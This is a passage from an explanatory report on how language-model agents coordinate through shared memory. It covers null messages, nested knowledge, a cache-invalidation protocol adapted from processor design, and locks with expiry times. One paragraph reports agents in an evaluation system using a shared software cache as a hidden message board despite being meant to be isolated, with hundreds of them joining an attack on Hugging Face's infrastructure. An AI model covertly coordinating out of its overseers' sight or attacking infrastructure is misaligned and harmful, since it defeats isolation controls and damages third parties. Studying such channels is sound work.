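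No rule required the partner to write by a certain time, so an agent that found the store empty could not conclude anything from it. The empty store therefore did not count as a null message. To learn from an empty file, T1 would need to know when W2 was due to write to it and when the entry would become visible.

Models also differed in how often they wrote anything down. Claude Sonnet 5 agents wrote something in only about a fifth of the runs with a shared store, so their partners usually had nothing to find. When the researchers put the missing half in the store beforehand, nearly all the agents of every model tested used it.

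The agents were probably not trying to communicate, since GPT-6 Astra wrote down its half of the number just as often when nobody else could see what it wrote. An agent that read its partner's half knew the number, but the partner did not know that anyone had read it. For the partner to know that the reader knew (nested knowledge), the reader would have to write something back and the partner would have to look again.

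A log of who read what can also be misleading. In one version of the experiment, GPT-5-nano agents read other agents' entries 76 times. In 61 of those reads, the agent was looking for its own earlier note, but another agent had saved something else under the same name.

Agents have found such channels outside controlled experiments too, so a lack of messages doesn't prove that agents aren't coordinating. Abrahamsson and colleagues report that in July 2026, agents in OpenAI's evaluation systems used a shared software cache as a message board, although they were supposed to be isolated from each other. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and counted about 1,200 agents on the board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

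### When a shared file is out of date

Shared memory can replace a message only if the reader can rely on what it reads. Suppose T1 reads that W2 is paused, and W2 resumes a moment later. T1's copy of the file is now out of date, and T1 can't tell until it reads the file again.

Processor designers faced the same problem when several processors kept copies of the same data, and Parakhin adapts one of their solutions to teams of agents. Each agent keeps a copy of a shared document. When one agent changes it, the software marks the old copies as invalid, and each agent fetches the new version only when it needs it. Only one agent may write at a time, version numbers always increase, and no agent may work from a copy that has been out of date for more than K steps. Parakhin checked these rules by computer for three agents and estimated the savings in a simulation, but did not test the rules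 with real language models.

Under the last rule, T1 knows only that the file was correct at some point in the last K steps. That is enough for facts that stay true, such as "M detected a fault at time 0", but not for "W2 is paused", which can stop being true. Chandy and Misra's theorem on losing knowledge implies that, without clocks, T1 can know that W2 is still paused only if W2 must wait for a message chain from T1 to reach it before resuming.

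A lock can enforce this. T1 locks W2's status, redirects the traffic and releases the lock, and the software keeps W2 paused until then. But if T1 crashes while holding the lock, W2 stays paused forever. Designers can avoid this by making locks expire after a set time, but T1 must then finish before the lock expires, which requires a reliable clock and a known limit on how long T1 takes to act.
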